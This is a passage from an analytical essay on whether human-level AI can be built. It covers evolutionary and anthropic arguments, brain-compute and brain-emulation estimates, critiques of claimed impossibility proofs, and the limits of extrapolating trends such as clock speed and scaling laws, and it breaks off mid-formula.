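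The Self-Indication Assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be vastly more observers if it arose on most planets with life. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, it favours easy evolution by a factor of 10^1000, enough to outweigh almost any biological evidence. Many people will find that suspicious. The same assumption implies that anyone who gives even the slightest credence to a world with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that such a world is real.

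Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, judging how hard it was for intelligence to evolve requires biological evidence. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own line of descent, but not elsewhere. Yet octopuses have large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If evolution produced such abilities several times from primitive nervous systems, evolving them from that starting point was probably not very hard.

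This evidence has two gaps. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the first nervous system could still have been a fluke. Only humans have reached human-level intelligence, and the methods that crows and octopuses use might not extend that far, just as a chess program can't easily learn to do anything else.

Timing provides further evidence, though it is mixed. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that there is no reason to expect the time intelligence typically takes to evolve to match the time a planet stays habitable, so it could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, most observers would find themselves on young planets, and we don't. So it is probably far longer, and most planets never produce intelligence.

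But the same reasoning limits how many strokes of luck there were. Call a step in evolution hard if it would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. So, among planets that complete them all within a habitable period T, the fraction that have finished by time t is

(t / T)^n.

Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, 21% (0.8^7) of the successful planets would have finished that early, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With 20 steps it is about 1%, and with 100 it is about one in five billion. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the last six million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

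This rules out a long series of lucky accidents. It doesn't limit how unlikely any single accident was, because on planets where intelligence evolves, a nearly impossible step takes about as long as a hard one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that biology gives the evolutionary argument mixed and perhaps moderate support under the Self-Sampling Assumption. Their conclusion seems fair, and it should make a reader somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, but it helps little in predicting when AI will reach that level.

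Chalmers's argument from emulation avoids the problem. Even if evolution needed extreme luck to produce the human brain, engineers don't need to repeat that luck, because they have billions of brains to study.

### The computing power of evolution and of a brain

Engineers could try to repeat evolution inside a computer, by generating programs at random, keeping the best and varying those. Shulman and Bostrom estimate what this would take. There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that would make 10^24 neurons, and the authors allow ten times as many to include all other animals. To squeeze a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run 10^9 times faster than life. Simulating one neuron in real time takes between about 1 and 10^10 operations per second, depending on the detail. (An operation here is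 one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.)

Shulman and Bostrom put the total at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. Their figures give 10^44 at the upper end, but at the lower end 10^25 × 10^9 × 1 is 10^34, not 10^31. The error hardly matters, because both lower figures are far beyond what current hardware can do. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second. Ten million of them would provide 10^22, a trillionth of the corrected lower figure.

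Engineers could develop intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems, and it often selected against intelligence because large brains need a lot of food. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding these inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They have no good way of telling which, so their estimate can't support a claim that the method is feasible.

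Running one brain takes far less computation than repeating the evolutionary history of all brains. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of estimating the amount, drawing on consultations with more than 30 experts. The method Carlsmith relies on most estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to perform the same tasks. Very roughly, a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal once a second or less. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, the total is roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

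Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 below 10%. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that his figures are rough calculations. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10^14 operations per second, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, could do 4 × 10^17. A single H100 chip can now do about 10^15, his central estimate.

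That doesn't make an H100 as capable as a brain, even potentially. Carlsmith's figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the strengths of the synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take 125,000 of them to store the synapse strengths. A more efficient design might need far less memory.

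The computer also needs the right software, and Carlsmith doesn't estimate how hard that is to create. In machine learning, training a system takes far more computation than running it once. One possible comparison is the computation a brain does as a person learns. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, which is about 10^9 seconds. Developers already use more than that to train a single large model. But a baby's brain also starts with whatever evolution built into it, and nobody knows how much of evolution's computation to add to the total for that.

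Estimates like Carlsmith's are still useful. If a brain's work had required 10^30 operations per second, nobody could have afforded to match it by any method that resembles a brain. As things stand, people probably don't lack the raw computing speed to build a machine with human abilities.

### Worms, flies and mice

If engineers could copy a brain, they wouldn't have to discover the software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would have the memory or would report that it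 was missing.

Emulating a brain requires its wiring diagram, known as a connectome, and recordings of how its neurons behave. Work on connectomes is further along than work on recordings, as the table shows.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete | Reproduce some specific behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Imaged; checking under way | Still short of data |
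| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Reproduce the activity of known circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Parts only | No emulation |
| Human | about 86 billion | Tiny parts only | Simplified simulations approaching this size |

The last row shows why a simulation's size can be misleading. Large clusters of chips have run networks with nearly as many simulated neurons as a human brain, but nobody knows how to connect those neurons the way a person's are connected. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

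The boldest claims are about the fruit fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the virtual fly stretched its legs, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. The brain model came from a 2024 paper in *Nature*, which used the connectome to predict which neurons respond to tastes and start a fly feeding. The predictions were impressive because the model used little information beyond which neurons connect, how strongly, and whether each excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

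The new part was the link between brain and body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released it. The original scan covered only the brain, so the company could not trace the real motor neurons, as Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains. Instead, it used the brain's signals to trigger movement patterns that came with the virtual body. The model's connections also never change, so the simulated fly can't form long-term memories.

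In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons. Within days, programmers had connected it to video games, including Doom and Beat Saber. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, took this as evidence that a mapped brain can process arbitrary input and make useful decisions. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, the fly's circuits did not handle the whole path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and made little use of visual input.

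A stricter test would help. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes that a simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real worm does, and should keep behaving like one instead of drifting away as errors build up. No animal emulation has clearly passed such a test.

Mapping a mouse brain is becoming cheaper. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that it would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to check the traced neurons. Its author, who also worked on the 2025 report, now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough, thanks to a way of enlarging brain tissue, protein labels that give neurons different colours, and AI that does the checking. At that price, about $1.40 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

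He finds it plausible that people alive today will see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, although a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. Falling prices are good evidence that somebody will map a mouse's brain, but weaker evidence that anyone will emulate one, because a map leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave, and nobody yet knows which of the missing details matter.

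### Working without being understood

In *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter*, Ted Chiang uses the roundworm to cast doubt on the hope of building better minds. Biologists have sequenced the worm's genome, traced the origin of every cell in its body and mapped every connection between its 302 neurons, but they still don't completely understand its behaviour. Chiang thinks this is a bad sign for our chances of understanding our own brains, which have 86 billion neurons.

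Scientists have had the worm's connectome, or wiring diagram, since 1986, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, but forty years later they still can't use it to reproduce the whole animal. Zanichelli and colleagues explain part of the reason. The diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves many of their properties open, and models still mostly omit the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Even recordings of a brain's ordinary activity often fit several different models equally well, so researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off to choose between them.

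But that is a shortage of data, not of understanding. With enough measurements, someone could in principle copy a worm's nervous system and run it without knowing why it works. By contrast, the developers of a language model know the exact value of every connection and can run the network whenever they like, yet they can explain only a small part of how it produces its answers. They didn't need that explanation to build the model, because training adjusts the connections automatically.

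Chiang considers the objection that people can make a system more intelligent without fully understanding it. He answers that they would need some "intelligence knob" to turn, and in 2021 he saw few good candidates. Larger networks and more training have since worked better than he expected, although that doesn't show how much further they can raise intelligence. The evolution of human intelligence shows even more clearly that intelligence can increase without anyone understanding how it works.

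The Wright brothers measured how much lift their wings produced while physicists were still working out why wings produce lift. From these measurements, they concluded before they left the ground that their machine should fly. Someone who builds a mind by training, without a theory of how it will work, needs equally good measurements or has to wait to see what the finished system can do.

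## Judging proofs that the machine cannot be built

Newcomb was wrong to think he had demonstrated that no machine could carry people far through the air, but some proofs of impossibility are correct. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. His proof holds no matter how fast computers become or how clever programmers are. An equally good proof that nobody can build AGI would settle the matter, however fast AI seemed to be improving.

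Some researchers think they have proved that an advanced AI system cannot be built. Such a proof needs more than a definition, because a definition alone can't settle whether a machine is possible.

### A system that mathematics can't capture

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith published the monograph *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022, and they restate its thesis in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

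1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. To match human intelligence, a computer would need an adequate model of the whole system that produces it.
5. So no computer will ever match human intelligence.

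Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A complex system evolves, and its parts depend on one another. Several forces act on it at once, it never settles into equilibrium, it behaves differently in different contexts, and it has no stable set of possible states. Faster computers wouldn't help, because people would still lack a model of the system.

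*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) points out that the book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for technology to rely on the predictions. If "complex" means that, step 2 is true almost by definition, but step 1 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If "complex" means only that a system has the features listed above, step 1 is plausible, but step 2 needs a separate defence. The textbook that Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems doesn't supply one. As Rapaport notes, the textbook rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them algorithmic.

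### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

The defence that Landgrebe and Smith offer for step 2 depends on the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Throwing one die a million times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does throwing a million dice once. For a quantity X that varies over time, the condition is that

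(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where the left side is the average over time in a single case and E[X] is the average over all cases.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, depending on a fair coin flip. If many players start with $100, half of them have $150 after one round and half have $60. The average is $105, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she started with. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

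After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, while a player who has won exactly half her rounds has 52 cents. About 86% of players have less than they started with. A few very lucky players account for the high average, so someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge her own likely result.

Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning faces a similar problem. Developers train a system until it makes few errors on a set of examples, and hope it will make few errors on later cases. Statistical theory supports that hope if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did among the examples. In a non-ergodic world the future contains cases that the past did not, so a good record in training doesn't guarantee few errors later. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are always like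 this, so nobody can collect an adequate set of examples.

The lack of a guarantee is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on these systems, but it doesn't show that they will fail. Drivers who learned in Britain have no guarantee of coping with Italian traffic, yet most manage.

The gamble is also easy to model, even though it is non-ergodic. The last two paragraphs contain a complete model of it, and a program given the results of a few hundred rounds could work out both multipliers and advise people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because those can't be treated as having recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the absence of patterns, which non-ergodicity doesn't establish. Human behaviour is full of recurrent patterns. People follow grammar, keep habits, and solve new problems with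 old methods. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture syntax, mostly correctly. Experiments are needed to find out how much further the patterns go.

### Not yet or not ever

According to Rapaport, the claim that mathematics can't model complex systems can mean either that nobody currently knows a method (the "Epistemic Cannot") or that no method can exist (the "Logical Cannot"). An impossibility proof needs the second, but he finds that the book's evidence supports only the first. The book examines the types of model that mathematicians have and concludes that each is inadequate. It gives Turing's result on the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility but offers no comparable proof.

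The book grants that mathematicians will find new types of model, but says the advance needed here would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leaders in the field have ruled it out. Rapaport names two of these leaders, Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and objects that citing them is an appeal to authority. He adds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, yet their descendants invented it. The opinions of great physicists are some evidence that a new mathematics of complex systems is unlikely to arrive soon, but they can't support the claim that it never will.

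Rapaport also objects to step 4. The book holds that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine to replace people in complex tasks in natural surroundings, and that self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. But people's predictions are inexact too, and nobody has proved that human drivers are safe. A self-driving car needs to have fewer or less serious accidents than they do. Driverless taxis already carry passengers through ordinary city traffic without such a proof.

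According to the book, even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results diverge from reality exponentially fast. This is a serious objection to long-range forecasts. A computer model of the atmosphere can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day three months ahead, because tiny errors in its starting data grow too quickly. But the model still produces realistic weather. Similarly, an approximate copy of someone's brain would soon think different thoughts from the original, but those thoughts could be just as intelligent. AGI has to be as capable as a person, but it doesn't have to predict what any particular person will do next.

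Rapaport goes further and suggests that imperfection may be necessary. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that any model has to ignore most of the world, and that a thinker who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Barry Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

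This reply rebuts the proof by showing that a perfect model is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that some imperfect model will be good enough. Rapaport leaves open how large the gap between model and world can be. In 2024, he also thought that language models only seemed to understand what they wrote. He expected progress to come from combining them with older methods, in which programmers write down rules and common-sense knowledge.

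### What the argument predicts

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, AI systems should keep failing at some things, and their writings name several. In a passage of their book that Rapaport quotes, they say that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Later in the year the book came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a neural network trained to do roughly that. Rapaport concedes in a note that its replies are arguably appropriate, but denies that it understands them. The word "any" partly protects Landgrebe and Smith's claim, since language models still lose track of conversations, though people do too.

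The book also predicts that inadequate models will answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question and will fail to understand puns. Current language models can usually explain puns and recognise emergencies. They make occasional mistakes at both, but this falls far short of the general failure that the argument implied.

In the 2026 restatement, Landgrebe and Smith predict more generally that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. As with Block's look-up table, there are some 10^100 plausible passages of 100 words. A training set of 10^14 words, more than almost any developer has used, contains at most 10^14 of them. So practically every long message that a person types is absent from the model's training data, and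 the model replies sensibly to most such messages.

Landgrebe and Smith probably mean new kinds of problem, not just new strings of words. They say the failure is already obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles to language models trained to reason step by step. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions and failed completely at large ones. The length of the solutions may explain some of this. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023, and few people could write out that many without a mistake. Another result fits the prediction better. One model could reliably solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but not a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The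 experimenters suggested that river crossings of that size were rare on the internet, so the model had probably seen few examples.

That is evidence that models from early 2025 did worse on unfamiliar problems. It would support an impossibility claim only if performance on new problems stayed poor however much developers improved the systems. Landgrebe and Smith themselves report that leading models solved roughly 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, when it appeared in 2025. Its makers used private code to keep it out of the models' training data. Models that could solve only problems whose answers they had seen would have scored close to zero. Chan and colleagues reported that by September 2026 the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, though not reliably.

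To their credit, Landgrebe and Smith say what sort of test would count, but not what score on it would prove them wrong. Without that score, they can treat every success as a partial model and every failure as confirmation.

### A proof that learning is intractable

A different argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, too many to be useful.

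van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so a program that thinks as people do may exist. Their claim is that nobody could find it in a realistic time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something b that a person might do in it, and strings of zeros and ones represent both. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, for which

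Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance of choosing a human-like behaviour at random. If people might do two of eight possible things, that chance is 25%, and Dr Ingenia's program has to beat 25% by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

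Everything else is in her favour. Her data contain no errors, she can use any existing or future learning method, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Consider a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples (x, y), where y is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program can predict y from x every time, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.
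2. This problem is intractable, by a theorem of Shuichi Hirahara from 2022.
3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a tractable learning method M.
4. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour. Run it many times, test the resulting programs on new samples and keep the best.
5. If the best program beats chance by enough, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does. With high probability the answer is right.
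6. So M would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, which contradicts step 2. Therefore M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys".

### Which distribution is hard to learn

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the mistake in step 4 above. Dr Ingenia's method only had to learn human behaviour, but step 4 gives it samples that may have nothing to do with human behaviour and assumes that it will learn from those as well. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn from every distribution an efficient process could generate. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently from examples.

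A proof that no machine can handle every possible input may not rule out a machine that handles the inputs it will meet in practice. For example, no program can shorten every file without losing information, because there are 2^n files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to compress to the same shorter file. Compression still works in practice because people's files contain text and pictures, which are full of patterns, whereas almost all of the 2^n possible files are random noise.

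Guerzhoy supports his diagnosis with what amounts to a parody argument. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so one can replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. The conclusion is then that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained one that did. The same substitution works for the task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. That task is certainly tractable, so a defender of the proof cannot answer the parody by saying that the three were lucky with an intractable problem.

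Van Rooij and her colleagues restrict D to distributions that an efficient process could generate, and they seem to regard this as an important limit. Guerzhoy answers that this still admits far too many distributions, including some in which people utter strings that no human would produce. He compares the proof to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its type are intractable in general. Some puzzles of that type have a structure that makes them easy, so one has to look at the particular puzzle.

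A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is one of the hard cases. It would also have to deal with inductive biases, a learning method's built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a structure suited to pictures. Nobody has shown that a structure suited to human behaviour exists, and Guerzhoy allows that nobody may ever find one, but this does not prove that none exists.

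The proof can't easily be repaired by pointing to people who carry out hard-to-learn procedures. A spy with a secret one-time pad, a list of random numbers used once to encode a message, produces text that no learner could predict. Guerzhoy says this is true but uninteresting, since the problem is unlearnable only because the pad is missing from the data. Another human without the pad couldn't predict the text either. If people mostly follow written procedures, such as long division, a system could learn them from the instructions.

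Some later papers in cognitive science cite the theorem as established, but it has a consequence that anyone can check. A system meets the theorem's requirement if it does better than random choice, and a random string of 100 characters is almost never a sensible reply. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet this requirement, but in ordinary conversation, language models give sensible replies far more often than random strings do.

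Their description of AI systems as wrong in exponentially many situations is less damaging than it sounds. There are 2^n situations of length n, so a system that is wrong in 1% of them is wrong in exponentially many. At n = 100, such a system would make about 10^28 mistakes and still be right 99% of the time. They could answer that today's successes come from short, simple situations and will disappear as n grows. But the theorem describes only how the difficulty grows and does not give the length at which it becomes unmanageable, and language models already handle inputs as long as a book.

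Van Rooij and her colleagues also argued against a different claim, that AGI is inevitable. They are right that anyone who says success is certain must have a workable method. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument applies to every computer, whether or not it learns. The philosopher J. R. Lucas proposed it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books published in 1989 and 1994. Kurt Gödel had proved that for any consistent and sufficiently rich set of mechanical rules for proving statements of arithmetic, there is a true statement G that the rules can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so she can do something that a computer following those rules can't. The standard reply is that Gödel's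 theorem tells her only that G is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the computer can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that she could know this about rules complicated enough to reproduce all of her own reasoning. Since people contradict themselves, her own rules may not even be consistent. Even if the argument worked, a machine that could never prove G might still outperform her at almost everything else. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that neural networks can't become AGI at any size, but includes an appendix against the Gödelian argument.

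### Three questions to ask of an impossibility proof

Landgrebe and Smith compare building AGI to building a perpetual-motion machine. The comparison sets a useful standard because the case against perpetual motion is about as strong as any argument that a machine cannot be built.

The first question is whether the proof covers every method or just one. Conservation of energy applies to any engine, whatever its parts. Landgrebe and Smith's argument covers only machines that need an adequate model of the human system. Van Rooij and colleagues allow any learning method, but their proof is about imitating people, and a machine can become capable without doing that. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any human. A proof that covers one method can still save engineers from wasting time on that method.

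A reader should also ask whether the proof rules out approximate success. Conservation of energy does, since an engine that gives out even 1% more energy than it takes in is impossible. Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but software tools can still tell that many programs will. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody can model a person exactly. Van Rooij and colleagues avoid this weakness by including approximate success in their definition of the problem.

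The last question is whether the same reasoning would rule out something that already exists. If it would, it contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet. No engine or animal creates energy, so the case against perpetual motion passes. Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't rule out human intelligence, because they deny that the brain works by running a mathematical model, but it did lead them to underestimate language models. The intractability proof is hard to reconcile with how children learn, as well as with ImageNet. A child learns to behave like the people around her from far fewer examples than a language model receives. Evolution has prepared her brain for the task, but that preparation is an inductive bias, and the proof is meant to cover learning methods with any inductive bias.

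## Extrapolating from current progress

Many people who expect AGI soon are relying on a graph that has risen for years and that they expect to keep rising, rather than on a design for AGI or a proof that it will come. This is extrapolation, which means inferring future or untested performance by continuing a measured trend.

Extrapolation can be excellent evidence. The Wright brothers measured lift on model wings a few inches long, then used the results to design an aircraft with a forty-foot wingspan. Four conditions gave them good reason to trust the calculation.

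- *The measure tracked the ability they wanted.* Lift is what holds an aeroplane up.
- *They knew what drove the trend.* They had an equation for lift that held for large wings as well as small ones.
- *The inputs could grow far enough.* Their engine supplied more power than the calculation called for.
- *The target lay on the same scale.* The full-sized machine needed more of the quantity they had measured on the models.

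A real trend can mislead if any of these conditions fails. For example, a boy who is 1.38 metres tall at ten and growing six centimetres a year would be 2.58 metres tall at thirty if the trend continued, but boys stop growing around the end of their teens.

### The end of faster clocks

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, ran at 0.74 megahertz, and its Pentium 4 reached 3,800 megahertz (3.8 gigahertz) in late 2004. Over those 33 years, clock speed doubled every 2.7 years on average. The fastest desktop processors now run at about 6 gigahertz, whereas another 22 years of growth at that rate would have taken them past 1,000 gigahertz.

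The graph gave no warning, because a curve that will later level off can look exponential until it does. The warning was in the mechanism. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had explained why smaller transistors could switch faster without overheating. The power a transistor uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor of 1.4. C falls by 1.4, V² falls by about 2, and f can rise by 1.4, so each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many fit into the same area, and the chip gets no hotter.

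But the voltage could not keep falling, because at very low voltages a transistor no longer switches off completely and leaks current. By the early 2000s designers had lowered the voltage from 5 volts to little more than 1. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from each square centimetre doubles with every generation.

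An observer in 2000 should therefore have watched chips' voltage and heat output. In 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that chips were on course to produce as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. Three years later Intel cancelled its plans for a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares today's best-known AI graph with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which held for more than 50 years. Clock speed rose along with the number of components for three decades, then stopped rising. Computers kept improving in other ways, because designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. A forecaster in 2000 needed to know whether her forecast depended on clock speed or on the number of components.

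In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson doubts that the inputs to AI can keep growing. She says that state-of-the-art experiments cost tens of millions of dollars, running them at ten or a hundred times the scale might be impossibly expensive, and AI already uses most of the data on the internet. Money has been less of a barrier than she feared. Companies have now spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, according to The Indian Express. But they can't increase their spending tenfold many more times, so a trend that depends on such increases must slow down unless something else replaces them.

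### The monkey in the tree

An older objection applies even when the inputs are plentiful. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, described a "first-step" fallacy, in which people see a computer do something badly for the first time and assume that a little more work will make it do it well. He thought the distance from doing something badly to doing it well was usually much longer than the distance already covered.

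The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the same complaint about AI as a whole. His brother Stuart compared the optimists to someone claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell repeats the comparison in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence as one of the field's recurring mistakes.

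Bar-Hillel's own example shows that the objection can apply to one method without ruling out others. In 1960 he described a boy who finds his lost toy box in "the pen". A translator has to realise that this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel said that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, and he dismissed the idea of giving a machine so much everyday knowledge. He was right that better dictionaries and grammar rules would not be enough, but language models now translate the passage correctly, using knowledge learned from text.

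The objection that AI progress may be like a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon also gives no way to tell which kinds of progress will stop short. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, launched in 1926, rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees, yet it was a step towards the moon. Nobody could have known this from its height alone. Engineers could calculate what a much larger rocket would do before anyone built it, because they had an equation, published by Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in 1903, that related a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its weight that was fuel. A monkey's climb up a tree provides no basis for a similar forecast about greater heights.

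### Forecasting a network before training it

AI developers can make forecasts of this kind about one quantity, a language model's loss. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39.

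*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and weights. Each tenfold increase in computation, with a well-chosen model size, reduced the remaining loss by about 11%. Such regularities are called scaling laws.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used scaling curves to improve a design. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers were making their networks too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The curves implied that a network a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, would perform better with the same amount of computation. The team built that network, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests.

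OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a bolder forecast. The company trained small models and fitted their losses to the formula

L(C) = a × C^b + c,

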